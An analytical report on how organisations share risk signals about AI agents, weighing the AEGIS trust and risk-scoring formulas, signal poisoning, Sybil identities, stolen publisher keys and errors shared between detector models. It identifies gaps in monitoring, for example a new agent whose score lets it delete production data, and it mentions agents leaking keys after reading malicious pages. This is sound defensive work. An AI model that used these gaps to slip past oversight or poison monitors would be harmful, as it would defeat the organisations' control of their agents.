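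The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions of SSF, CAEP and a related profile in September 2025. Companies first tested their products against the final SSF and CAEP the next month, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, names Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. He co-wrote CAEP and was chief technology officer of SGNL, another adopter, so he had an interest in presenting CAEP as a success.

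The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out what a product must support to work with others, including how transmitters and receivers authorise each other. On 15 September, the working group decided to revise the draft after feedback and then restart its reviews, which take 75 days in total (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

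*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) could cover agents, because its scope includes "human or robotic users" (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). In an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing, Sato points out that CAEP can announce the end of a session but does not specify the recovery. The draft proposes records for each stage of an agent's recovery, including human review and the return of its credentials. Neither document is evidence that anyone yet uses SSF for agents.

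SSF would have helped with only part of the key theft. If the stolen key had opened a session at a supplier, the company could have sent the supplier an event, and the supplier could have ended the session. The same event would be no use to an unconnected company, which has no such session to end. To warn that company about the pattern, somebody would have to define a new profile, which SSF allows. That looks easier than asking companies to install a second delivery system.

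Even with a new profile, subscribers in a wider network would still have to decide whether to trust warnings from organisations they have never dealt with. CAEP is for transmitters and receivers that already cooperate.

### Five factors in publisher trust

Article VIII bases publisher trust on five factors but gives only their names, so the descriptions here are interpretations.

| Factor | What it would measure | Weakness |
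|---|---|---|
| Baseline identity class | What kind of organisation the publisher is | A famous company may know little about agents |
| Historical accuracy | How often its past signals were right | Somebody has to check them and report back |
| Signal quality | Whether its signals are complete and usable | A false signal can be complete too |
| Audit posture | Whether outsiders have checked its governance | The audit may not have covered its warnings |
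| Federation reputation | What other members think of it | Members can praise one another |

Historical accuracy is the most relevant factor and the hardest to measure. A publisher with two correct signals out of two has a record of 100%, and one with 190 out of 200 has a record of 95%, but the longer record is better evidence. To account for this, a subscriber can add one correct and one incorrect signal to each publisher's total, much like the adjustment for rare transitions in a baseline. The first publisher then scores 75% and the second about 95%.

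Subscribers also have to agree on what counts as a wrong warning. If the company's warning matches nothing at ten subscribers, the thefts may still have happened without the pattern spreading. A report of no matches should lower a publisher's measured accuracy only if the publisher claimed the attack was widespread.

Combining the factors in one score can hide a poor record. If a subscriber gave all five equal weight, a publisher with 0.9 on four factors and 0.2 on accuracy would get 0.76. It would look fairly reliable, even though most of its warnings had been wrong. Moens raised a similar objection to the early trust score for agents, yet the project kept a composite score for publishers. Requiring a minimum accuracy score would deal with the worst cases.

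Another proposal, the IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), concerns agents, but two of its ideas would also help subscribers judge publishers. It ties each trust score to a specific moment and lists the separate inputs behind it. If a subscriber had the same information about publishers and wanted to know only whose warnings had been right, it could ignore audit results.

The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation* (2026), dated 6 March, allowed one organisation to send another a signed trust score for a user or agent, which the recipient could give 30% of the weight in its own assessment. Nine days later, the project's revision of RFC-0004 ruled out circulating trust scores as attestation messages. One risk of sharing scores is that two members may each trust a third only because the other does, when neither has any evidence. The change also leaves subscribers with fewer ways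 to learn a publisher's reputation, though they can still look at the outcomes of disputes, which RFC-0018 makes public.

### How trust falls during silence

A publisher's trust score declines while it sends nothing, because its staff, security and practices may have changed. RFC-0004 quotes the formula from section 3.8 of GFN-1:

trust after t = starting trust × e^(−0.01t)

The quotation gives no unit for t, but it is most likely days, because the AEGIS Initiative applies the same constant per day when it discounts old risk data. The risk formula counts a publisher's signals only if the publisher scores at least 0.60. With t in days, a publisher that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.60 when e^(−0.01t) = 0.60/0.90, so t = ln(1.5)/0.01, or 40.5 days, and its signals no longer count on day 41. If t were in hours, the same fall would take less than two days, which seems too fast.

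| Starting trust | After 30 days | After 90 days | First day below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 41 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 16 |

Trust in agents decays more slowly than trust in publishers. The March trust model for users and agents uses a decay constant of 0.0038 per day, so an inactive agent that started at 0.90 would take 107 days to fall below 0.60. The project does not explain in that document why trust in publishers should decay almost three times as fast.

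Trust falls furthest for organisations that rarely have anything to report. If a hospital starts at 0.90 and reports nothing for a year, its trust will be about 0.02 when it finds its first serious attack. The hospital may have watched its agents carefully all year and found nothing, but the formula lowers its trust just as it would for an organisation that had stopped looking.

Publishers could avoid the decline by sending signals that nobody needs. If any valid signal restarted the clock, a publisher with a score of 0.90 could stay above 0.60 by sending one every 40 days, or about nine a year, which would be a minor nuisance. To keep its score within 5% of the maximum, it would have to send one every five days, or 73 a year. If all 20 organisations in a network did this, they would send 1,460 signals a year, each of which a subscriber might have to read.

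The accuracy factor would discourage false signals but not trivial ones. For example, a warning that agents sometimes request unregistered capabilities would improve the publisher's record because it is true, even though it is useless.

It would be better to let publishers show that they are still active without issuing a warning. A publisher could stop its score from declining by reporting a monthly count of sessions examined, with no suspicious ones found, or by reporting sightings of other publishers' patterns. Subscribers would have to trust the count, but a false count would do less harm than a false warning. The score could also fall towards a new member's score instead of towards zero, because subscribers still know more about a publisher with a good record and a year of silence than about a new member.

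### False and malicious signals

The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS ATM-1 Attack Vectors & Exploitation Techniques* (2026) lists "federation signal poisoning" as a high-severity threat that needs mitigation within a month. It describes attackers forging reports, resending old messages and creating groups of fake members. The companion document, *AEGIS ATM-1 Mitigations & Defense Strategies* (2026), assigns none of its controls to this threat. Signatures, the clock window and publisher trust provide some protection, but none was designed to check whether a claim is true.

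There is little evidence of how well AEGIS's defences work. Tannenbaum claims in a preprint's abstract that GFN-1 has "game-theoretic Sybil resistance", meaning resistance to one owner with many identities. But *Cross-Cutting Runtime Enforcement for Agentic AI* (Tannenbaum, April 2026) described AEGIS as a reference implementation, not a production system. *RFC-0009* (AEGIS Initiative, 2026) reserves space for a register that would match each of the project's architectural claims with outside evidence, but the register was empty in March.

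#### Invented attacks

A publisher can falsely report an attack inside its own systems, where nobody else can check. Subscribers can still test parts of the signal. The company's warning included a search that matched eight ordinary sessions in about 4,000. If the same search matches 900 of a subscriber's 4,000 sessions, the signal is of little use there, whether or not the publisher is honest. If the search matches nothing, the warning could still be true or false. The publisher may have invented a pattern that is rare everywhere, or the attack may be real but not have reached that subscriber.

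Under AEGIS's scoring rules, all shared signals together add at most 1 point to a request's risk score, which limits the damage false reports can do automatically. They can cause a denial only if the request already scores above 7, and the runtime would have held that request for review anyway. Requests that score between 4 and 5 are more exposed, because false reports could send them to a person instead of letting them go straight through. Fraudulent reports are therefore more likely to cause many unnecessary reviews than the widespread denials in the project's example of poisoning, unless staff respond to the reports by changing their rules.

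#### Many identities under one owner

If a subscriber believes a warning because five publishers agree, an attacker has a reason to pose as five publishers. One defence is to make each identity expensive. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft for identifying autonomous systems, links identities to security hardware, so that creating 100 would require 100 devices. Identities that exist only in software receive less trust. This would stop someone who wanted to create a million identities for free, but not a company that could afford 20 devices. The draft also accepts virtual security chips, many of which can run on one computer, so the registry would have to give them less weight than physical ones.

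The IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), also a draft, bases trust on past dealings between members. One of its methods treats those dealings as links with limited capacity and calculates how much trust can flow through them from the subscriber to another member. If an attacker creates 100 identities that deal mainly with one another and connect to real members through only two links, each able to carry three units, the group can receive at most six units, however many identities it contains. The subscriber must apply that limit to the whole group, because each identity might receive all six units if scored separately.

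This method cannot stop an attacker who builds real links through months of useful work, and it penalises honest newcomers because they also have few links. For attestations, RFC-0018 lets an established member sponsor a new one, and the sponsor's own trust score falls if the new member misbehaves. A person must approve each sponsor the first time it appears. The AEGIS Initiative acknowledges that sponsorship will cause delays and that organisations may not want the liability.

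#### A compromised trusted publisher

An attacker who steals a trusted publisher's signing key can send false signals that pass every technical check and go to automatic intake. Subscribers are also more likely to believe these signals because of the publisher's long record of accuracy.

The main defence against a stolen key is to revoke it and tell every member quickly. For revoked attestations, the target in RFC-0018 is for 95% of notices to reach subscribers less than 60 seconds after they are issued. Under Article VIII, a good reputation cannot override a security revocation. But nobody can issue a notice until the theft is discovered. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' message board for weeks before it understood what they were doing, and a stolen key could go unnoticed for as long. Routine key changes would limit the damage only slowly, since the default interval in RFC-0018 is a year.

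Publishers could require two people to approve each outgoing signal and keep the signing key on a separate machine. Subscribers could quarantine even a trusted publisher's signals if it suddenly sent far more than usual. Neither measure would stop a single, carefully written false signal from an attacker who controlled the publisher's systems. Subscribers should therefore record which signal led to each block or rule, so that they can find and undo the changes once they learn of the attack.

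#### Harm to a competitor

A publisher might also report that a competitor's agent or tool server was dangerous, which would be damaging under the attestation rules in RFC-0018. A continuously monitored organisation can have its attestation revoked automatically if a publisher in class L1 or above names it in a high-severity signal. An organisation that fails a routine check gets 14 days to correct the problem, but the draft does not give that time to an organisation accused in a signal.

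One high-severity signal could delay a replacement attestation for 37 days. The draft does not allow an attestation if such a signal has named the applicant during the period under examination, which is normally at least 30 days, or in the seven days before it. This second rule, as written, does not require the signal to come from a highly trusted publisher.

The accused organisation has little recourse. Under the draft, only members in class L1 or above can start a dispute, and they can challenge an attestation but not the signal that led to its revocation. An organisation can reapply after a revocation once it has addressed the reason, but an innocent one has nothing to fix. These rules are hard to reconcile with Article VIII, under which signals are only advisory.

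The AEGIS Initiative penalises some bad accusations by reducing trust in a member that loses a frivolous dispute. That penalty may not deter a company that expects to win a contract while its competitor has no attestation. The draft should require support from an independent publisher, or review by a person, before a signal can revoke anything.

If the accusation is true, waiting would leave other organisations relying on a dangerous member. The draft's rule for failed routine checks could be a compromise. Under that rule, an organisation's attestation remains valid for 14 days with a visible warning. Doing the same after an accusation would alert others immediately and give the accused time to respond.

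## Turning received signals into decisions

Suppose the company's warning about the stolen keys reaches an insurer whose agents also install outside software. The warning has passed the technical checks and the insurer trusts the publisher, but somebody still has to decide how to respond. That decision should depend on how likely the warning is to apply to the insurer's own agents and how much trouble a mistake would cause.

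### Five possible responses

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Search old logs | A pattern that the insurer can translate into its own tool names | A few hours of an analyst's time |
| Watch (record new matches without alerting anyone) | A reason to think the threat is still current | An occasional look at the list |
| Add a detection rule | A search of old logs that produced a manageable number of matches | Analysts investigate harmless sessions every month |
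| Require human review | A confirmed attack elsewhere, on agents with similar tools and permissions | Legitimate work waits, and fails if nobody answers |
| Block | A confirmed match in the insurer's own logs, or several independent reports | Legitimate work stops |

A log search needs the least evidence because it doesn't interfere with any agent. With 10,000 installation sessions a month, the insurer should expect about 20 harmless matches. At 15 minutes each, an analyst could clear them in five hours. The insurer can also use the search to estimate the effects of stronger responses. Each month, a detection rule would raise about 20 false alerts, and a block on the same pattern would stop about 20 legitimate installations.

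If the analyst finds part of a credential in an outgoing message, the insurer has its own evidence of a theft and no longer has to rely on the publisher. It can revoke the key and block the address the same day. If the search finds nothing, the attack may not have arrived yet, so it is sensible to keep watching. The insurer can add an alert later if matches start to appear or another publisher reports the same pattern.

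Each detection rule adds little work, but many rules together add a lot. If the insurer turned 50 signals into rules, each with 20 false alarms a month, analysts would spend 250 hours a month on false alarms, which is more than one person's full-time work. Each rule therefore needs an end date and an owner who can delete it.

Human review can block an action without anyone intending it. When an AEGIS runtime escalates an action, the reviewer has an hour to verify the agent's identity, confirm the justification and approve the request before it expires. AEGIS (2026) lists "absence of approval yields denial" among the protocol's basic properties. A false alarm when nobody is on duty would therefore stop the installation. In a worked example in *AEGIS Risk Scoring Algorithm* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the security team has only 300 seconds before an automatic denial.

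Blocking is sometimes less trouble than review. If no agent at the insurer has contacted the attacker's address in the past 90 days, blocking it will probably disrupt nothing, so one credible warning is enough. Blocking every installing agent's access to the secret store would stop all installations, so the insurer should have much better evidence before doing that.

The AEGIS Initiative's sample response to an anomaly alert takes every step at once instead of building up in this way. The runtime revokes the agent's credentials for 24 hours, requires review of everything the agent does and notifies the security team. That might suit a confirmed theft, but for an unconfirmed warning from outside, the insurer should start by notifying the security team.

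### The AEGIS risk formula

AEGIS automates part of the decision. If the insurer's policies allow an action, the runtime scores it on five factors, each from 0 to 10, and combines them with fixed weights. With simpler names for the factors, the formula from the AEGIS Initiative is:

risk = 0.30 × failures + 0.25 × distrust + 0.20 × sensitivity + 0.15 × anomaly + 0.10 × shared signals

Failures are the share of the agent's recent actions that failed, multiplied by ten. Distrust is one minus the agent's trust score, also multiplied by ten. Sensitivity is the capability's base risk, adjusted for context (it doubles for a production system). The anomaly factor measures how unusual the action is for this agent. Each relevant signal from another organisation adds 2 to the last factor, up to a maximum of 10.

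The runtime allows an action that scores 2 or less. Above 2 and up to 5, it allows the action under closer monitoring. Above 5 and up to 8, it holds the action for a person, and above 8, it denies the action.

In the scheme's worked example, an agent with a trust score of 0.80 searches a production security system at 3 a.m. The table also includes a version of this example with five signals.

| Factor | Value | Points with one signal | Points with five signals |
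|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Distrust | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anomaly | 7.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Shared signals | 2.0 or 10.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 2.87 | 3.67 |

In both cases, the runtime allows the search under closer monitoring. A sixth signal would change nothing, because the last factor has already reached 10 and contributes its maximum of 1.0 point.

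Other organisations can also affect the risk score through the agent's trust score. In the trust model from AEGIS (2026), their opinion of the agent has a weight of 0.20. If they all went from complete trust to none, the agent's trust score would fall by 0.20, distrust would rise by 2.0 and the risk score would rise by 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5. Even with five signals and this maximum effect on trust, the search would score 4.17 and go ahead.

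A more dangerous request can also be allowed. Suppose a new agent asks to delete production data while five current risk signals apply to that capability. New agents start with a trust score of 0.50, which contributes 1.25 points. Deletion has a base risk of 9.0, which the formula doubles for production and caps at 10, adding 2.0 points. The signals add 1.0. The agent has no failures, and the runtime gives agents without a history an anomaly score of zero, so neither adds points. The total is 4.25, so the agent can delete the data unless a policy forbids it.

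### Contradictions in the specification

The formula can miss signals it is supposed to count. It matches them by capability, but the AEGIS Initiative does not require a risk signal to name one. Read literally, the code cannot count a risk signal even if the publisher names the right capability, because it looks for a field called "category" and risk signals use "risk_category" instead. Circumvention reports and incident notices do have a "category" field, but the sample warning in the scoring document does not, so the code would miss that too.

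When the code does find signals, it counts messages instead of publishers. One of the document's examples mentions three reports "from different sources", but the code never checks the source. Five updates from one publisher about a single theft would have the same effect as reports from five companies that had each discovered a theft. The code also ignores confidence. According to the document, recent signals should carry more weight, but the code weights all signals from the past 24 hours equally.

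One of the document's tests fails. In it, a user with a 98% success rate and two medium-severity signals queries a production system at three in the morning, and the expected score is between 5 and 8. The test doesn't give the user's trust score, but the preceding test gives the same user 0.95. With that figure, and with the base risk and anomaly score from the worked example, the query gets 0.06 points for failures, 0.125 for distrust, 1.00 for sensitivity, 1.05 for the anomaly and 0.40 for the signals. The total is about 2.6, so the runtime would allow the query instead of escalating it. Raising the anomaly score to its maximum would bring the total to only 3.1. With the original anomaly score, the user would need a trust score of zero to get past 5, and the total would then be 5.01.

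The trust model has a separate set of limits for human review, and they conflict with the cut-offs of 2, 5 and 8:

| Trust score | Review required above |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10, so never |

Under these limits, a user with a trust score of 0.95 would never face review, regardless of the test's expected result. The agent in the worked example, with a trust score of 0.80, would need review only above 8, but the scoring document denies everything above 8. A runtime that applied both documents would therefore allow or deny each of that agent's requests without human review. The trust model also multiplies a capability's base risk by between 0.5 and 3, depending on the agent's trust, but the scoring formula omits this step.

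The formula dates from 6 March and combines threat detection with an agent's track record. The 15 March revision of RFC-0004 separated the two, which casts doubt on the whole formula. In the worked example, the unusual hour adds 1.05 points, but raising an agent's trust from 0.50 to 0.95 removes 1.125, which more than cancels it. The revision also bans circulating trust scores, which would rule out the 0.5 points from other organisations' opinions of an agent. But the AGP-1 index still requires every compliant server to calculate the five-factor score. An engineer could run the threat checks first and use the score only for requests that pass them, although the documents do not describe this arrangement.

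Tannenbaum has also published a second score, which runs from 0 to 100 and has no factor for shared signals. In one of his examples, a new agent with minor violations tries to read a production system's password file, scores 75 and has to wait for a person. *AEGIS Risk Scoring Model* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which explains the score, includes a sensible rule that missing information about an important factor "cannot default to low risk". The AGP-1 formula breaks this rule for new agents. If it used a middle value of 5 for the deleting agent's missing anomaly score and missing failure record, the total would rise from 4.25 to 6.5, and a person would have to approve the deletion. Tannenbaum labels both the second score and its explanation informational, so a builder who follows the AEGIS rules has to use AGP-1's weaker treatment of missing information.

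### An outside alert that revokes trust

Article VIII, from the AEGIS Initiative, summarises the role of shared signals as "Federation advises. Governance decides." The trust model makes an exception for a high-confidence alert from another organisation, which it lists alongside key theft and attempts to gain extra privileges as a reason to revoke an agent's trust immediately. The runtime then denies all the agent's pending requests, sets its trust to zero and notifies other organisations. The agent cannot recover until somebody intervenes manually.

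The trust model gives the insurer no way to switch the rule off, so the insurer's choice to install AEGIS is not a convincing reason to call the decision its own. The rule also conflicts with Article VIII, under which local authority "is never delegated to federation peers". Attestations have a similar problem, because the AEGIS Initiative's draft also lets a signal revoke them automatically.

The rule is also out of proportion to the rest of the scheme. Five warnings about a capability can add only 1.0 point to a request's score, while one alert about an agent can stop all its pending work. The trust model doesn't define "high-confidence", set a minimum level of publisher trust or require a second report. Yet the alert has oddly little effect on later requests. With its trust at zero, the agent in the worked example would score 4.87 for the same search, so the scoring formula alone would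 allow the next attempt, though the trust model's separate review limits would hold it for a person to check.

Revocations could also spread between organisations on very little evidence. If the insurer revokes an agent's trust because of one alert and announces this, another subscriber may treat the announcement as a high-confidence alert and revoke trust too. A third organisation would then see two revocations that appear to confirm the alert, although only the original publisher had any evidence. A revocation notice should therefore identify the alert that caused it, and subscribers should not count the notice and the alert as separate evidence.

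It would be safer to let an outside alert suspend an agent for an hour while an analyst searches the insurer's logs. The suspension should end automatically if the analyst finds no match. An hour's delay from a false alarm would be acceptable for most agents, but not for one that handles emergency payments or keeps a hospital system running. The insurer could exempt those agents and send their alerts straight to the person on duty.

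### Reasons to keep the weight low

The small weight on shared signals in the worked example is justified because a signal about a capability raises the score of every request for that capability. A warning about log searches would raise the scores of the insurer's ordinary searches and of searches by security agents investigating the attack. If the weight were 0.30 instead of 0.10 and the other weights stayed the same, five signals would raise the example's score to 5.67. Every similar search would then wait for a person, at a time when the security team needed results quickly.

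A larger weight would also increase the effect of false signals. AEGIS (2026) rates communication between organisations as a medium-risk attack surface, and any influence over other members' runtimes is useful to an attacker. At the present weight, five false signals from a trusted publisher can cause extra reviews of requests that already score above 4. At three times the weight, they could cause extra reviews of requests that score just above 2, including much routine work.

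The insurer's own records are usually better evidence about its agents than shared signals are. The runtime cannot determine from a signal whether the agent making a particular request has read a malicious page.

These arguments support a low weight in a general score, but they don't justify a weak response to a good warning. The insurer will get more from the company's signal by turning its pattern into a rule, which could hold the final message for review and leave ordinary key fetches alone. On the company's figures, the rule would affect about 20 harmless installations in 10,000, while a larger weight on the capability would affect all 10,000.

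### How much several reports prove

A signal is corroborated when an independent observation elsewhere supports it. Corroboration is weaker evidence the more often publishers would make the same report by mistake.

Suppose the insurer's agents use an outside tool server that checks software licences, and other organisations begin to report that the server is stealing keys. Before any report, the insurer puts the probability that the server is stealing keys at 1 in 10,000. Each organisation that uses the server has a 60% chance of detecting and reporting the theft if it is happening, and a 1% chance of reporting it by mistake if it is not. A report is therefore 0.60/0.01 = 60 times as likely if the server is stealing keys than if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies the odds of theft by 60.

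| Independent reports | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| One | 60 to 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Two | 3,600 to 9,999 | 26% |
| Three | 216,000 to 9,999 | 96% |

A single report that a server is malicious is very probably wrong, even though the publisher's false-alarm rate is only 1%, because so few servers are malicious. After two more such reports, the server very probably is malicious.

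The probability also helps the insurer choose a response. Suppose a theft would cost it $100,000, mostly for replacing keys and checking what they opened. A response that would prevent the whole loss is worthwhile if it costs less than $100,000 multiplied by the probability of theft.

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Search old logs | $200 | 0.2% |
| Hold the server's calls for review | $2,000 | 2% |
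| Block the server and find another | $40,000 | 40% |

One report justifies the search, two justify review and three justify the block. A search prevents a loss only if it finds something. If it detected only half of real thefts, its threshold would double to 0.4%, which is still below the 0.6% that follows from one report. The dollar figures are invented, but the insurer can estimate its own from the number of calls to the server and the time a review takes.

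The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. With the 93% detection and 7% false alarms that Zavrak measured for his best classifier, each report would multiply the odds by only 13, and three reports would give a probability of 19%. Publishers can make their reports more reliable by having analysts check alerts before sending them. This lowers the false-alarm rate, though analysts may dismiss a few real attacks.

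Organisations that investigated and found nothing also provide evidence. Each has a 40% chance of missing a server that is stealing keys and a 99% chance of reporting nothing if the server is harmless, so each such result multiplies the odds of theft by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. If five organisations investigated and three reported a theft, the probability would be 78% instead of 96%. If ten investigated and only three reported one, it would be less than 4%.

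This is a good reason for subscribers to send sightings with a count of zero, since otherwise the insurer sees the three alarming reports but not the seven reassuring ones. But the calculation assumes that the server behaves the same way for every member. If an attacker stole keys only from banks, the other members would find nothing, and their reports would be irrelevant to a bank.

The AEGIS formula gives corroboration much less influence. In this example, going from one signal to three raises the probability of theft from 0.6% to 96% but adds only 0.4 to the risk score. A formula can reasonably add a fixed amount for each report, because each independent report also raises the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. The AEGIS formula is wrong to add the same amount for every message, regardless of the publisher's error rate or whether the reports are independent.

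### Reports that share an AI model

Multiplying by 60 for each report is valid only if a false alarm at one organisation does not make a false alarm at another more likely. Suppose three publishers use the same AI model to screen their agents' sessions, and the model wrongly flags the server's new licence notice as hidden instructions. All three will then falsely report an attack.

The following table shows the effect of varying the chance that each further publisher repeats an existing false alarm, while keeping real detections independent.

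| Chance of repeating a false alarm | Probability after one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.6% | 26% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

If the publishers repeat one another's mistakes half the time, the third report adds almost no evidence. Given the costs above, the insurer should search its logs but not hold the server's calls or block the server. Each further report of this kind would multiply the odds by only 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, so it would take about 27 reports to justify the block.

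There is good evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often.

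Choosing models from different suppliers does less to avoid shared errors than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

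These studies tested exam questions and forecasts, so they do not provide a number for the table. A detector that checks whether a credential appears in an outgoing message may share few errors with one that relies on a model's judgement. Still, the results make the 1% row hard to defend for publishers whose detectors run on leading models. The insurer should assume some dependence unless it has evidence against it.

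A shared model can also affect the agents that the detectors are monitoring. Suppose agents at three companies run on the same model, read the same badly worded page on the licence server and send their keys to the wrong address. All three reports of leaked keys are true and are strong evidence that agents on this model behave dangerously when they read such a page. They are much weaker evidence that someone has taken over the server, because the model's behaviour could explain all three. Blocking the server would stop these leaks but leave the agents likely to make the same mistake on another supplier's page. The insurer should ask which claim the reports support before choosing a response.

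Asking another AI model to check a warning may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Similarly, an insurer that has a model review the publisher's evidence may get a confident confirmation of the publisher's mistake.

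Shared errors can also spread one wrong decision across a whole network. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches, so not all the agreement was error. But if one model misjudged a harmless tool server, the server could likewise lose access to most of a network at once, and its owner would struggle to show that 20 organisations had made the same mistake.

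AEGIS (2026) lists the simultaneous failure of all its defences as a remaining risk, which it accepts on the condition that the defences are not correlated. The insurer should apply the same condition to publishers. It needs to know which model each publisher's agents and detectors use, whether several publishers buy warnings from the same supplier, and whether a report comes from the publisher's own logs. A company that reads a warning adds some evidence if it then finds the pattern in its own logs, but none if it only repeats the warning.

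Suppose the insurer receives five signals about the licence server. Three come from publishers that screen sessions with the same model, and the fourth repeats one of those three. The fifth comes from a company that compared the server's tool descriptions with last month's copies and found new instructions to send keys elsewhere. Until it knows more, the insurer should treat the first four as one report and the fifth as another. With the error rates above, that gives a probability of 26%, which is enough to hold the server's calls for review but not to block the server. If all five signals matched, the AEGIS formula would count them separately and add the maximum of 1.0 point.

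## Membership, confidentiality and legal protection

The insurer can give less weight to related reports only if publishers tell it which models they use and whether each warning came from their own logs. A company will share these details more readily if it knows who will read them and what readers may do with them, so a network needs rules on both before members are likely to report candidly.

### Rules to settle before the first signal

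*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. It classifies each system by its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what the reports cover, whether the law requires them, who learns the reporter's name and what happens afterwards. A network for risk signals has to make similar choices and also decide how to treat members that receive signals but send none.

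| Rule | Looser version, and its drawback | Stricter version, and its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any organisation that runs agents; an attacker could join too | Organisations that pass a check; warnings miss those still waiting |
| Who runs the network | Its members; the largest may protect themselves | An outside body; it needs money and staff who understand agents |
| Who sees a report | Every subscriber; leaks are more likely | A few analysts; subscribers wait for a summary |
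| Whether subscribers learn the publisher's name | Yes; the publisher risks embarrassment | No; subscribers can't check its record |
| What happens to members that only receive | Nothing; other members may stop sending | They lose access; their agents stay exposed |

If publishers' names were hidden from everyone, no one could tell whether five reports came from five organisations. A confidential system avoids this because the body that receives the reports knows the names but does not pass them on. In the licence server case, that body could tell the insurer that three of the five reports came from publishers with the same screening model, without naming them.

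The network should also accept reports from organisations other than the one that runs the agent. In a US aviation system for collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated other sources, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Several organisations can also hold evidence of an agent incident. Hugging Face and the unnamed company where agents stored their files both had records of the July attack that OpenAI did not have.

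### Members that receive but do not send

Suppose the company and the insurer each find one dangerous pattern. Sending a warning costs the sender $5,000, mostly for staff time and the risk of embarrassment, and saves the recipient $8,000.

| | Insurer sends | Insurer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company sends | Each gains $3,000 | Company loses $5,000; insurer gains $8,000 |
| Company stays silent | Company gains $8,000; insurer loses $5,000 | Neither gains anything |

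The company is $5,000 better off staying silent whatever the insurer does, and the same is true for the insurer. If both stay silent, each misses a gain of $3,000. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from others' contributions without making any.

Members of a larger network have the same temptation to withhold warnings. If 20 members each send one warning a year, and each warning saves every other member $1,000, a member gains $19,000 from the others' warnings and spends $5,000 to send its own. A member that sends nothing still gains the $19,000.

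Two companies that exchange warnings for years can each pressure the other to keep sharing, because either can stop if the other does. This is harder with 20 members, especially since nobody can tell whether a silent company found nothing or withheld what it found.

The network could cut off members that never contribute. A silent member would then lose $19,000 to save $5,000, so it would do better to send warnings. But sending a warning covers its cost only if at least five other members are also sending them, so the first few to start would lose money. The rule would also penalise members that had searched and found no match, as the AEGIS trust score does, unless the network counted those searches as contributions.

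The threat of exclusion doesn't work for the most serious incidents. If publishing a warning would expose a member to $50,000 in legal costs, the threat of losing $19,000 through exclusion won't persuade it to publish. The network would get routine warnings but miss some of the most instructive ones unless it could reduce the cost of publishing them.

Two theoretical models disagree about how sharing affects a company's own spending on security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), found that companies that share spend less because they can reach the same level of security for less money. They also found that each company tries to free ride unless it has some incentive to share. Gal-Or and Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), found that sharing and spending on security technology reinforce each other,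 and that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries.

Either effect is plausible for agents. A shared pattern saves an analyst the work of discovering it, but searching for the pattern requires a detailed log of the agents' actions, so a company without one has a reason to buy a runtime.

### What SAFE would require

SAFE would rely on a duty to report instead of excluding members that do not report. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, published the proposal on 4 August 2026.

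According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures. Its reviews would cover the whole system around an agent, including models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human work and suppliers. Where appropriate, it could publish tests, detection rules and sample configurations. A detection rule could serve much the same purpose as a pattern in a risk signal, but SAFE would publish it only after analysing the reports.

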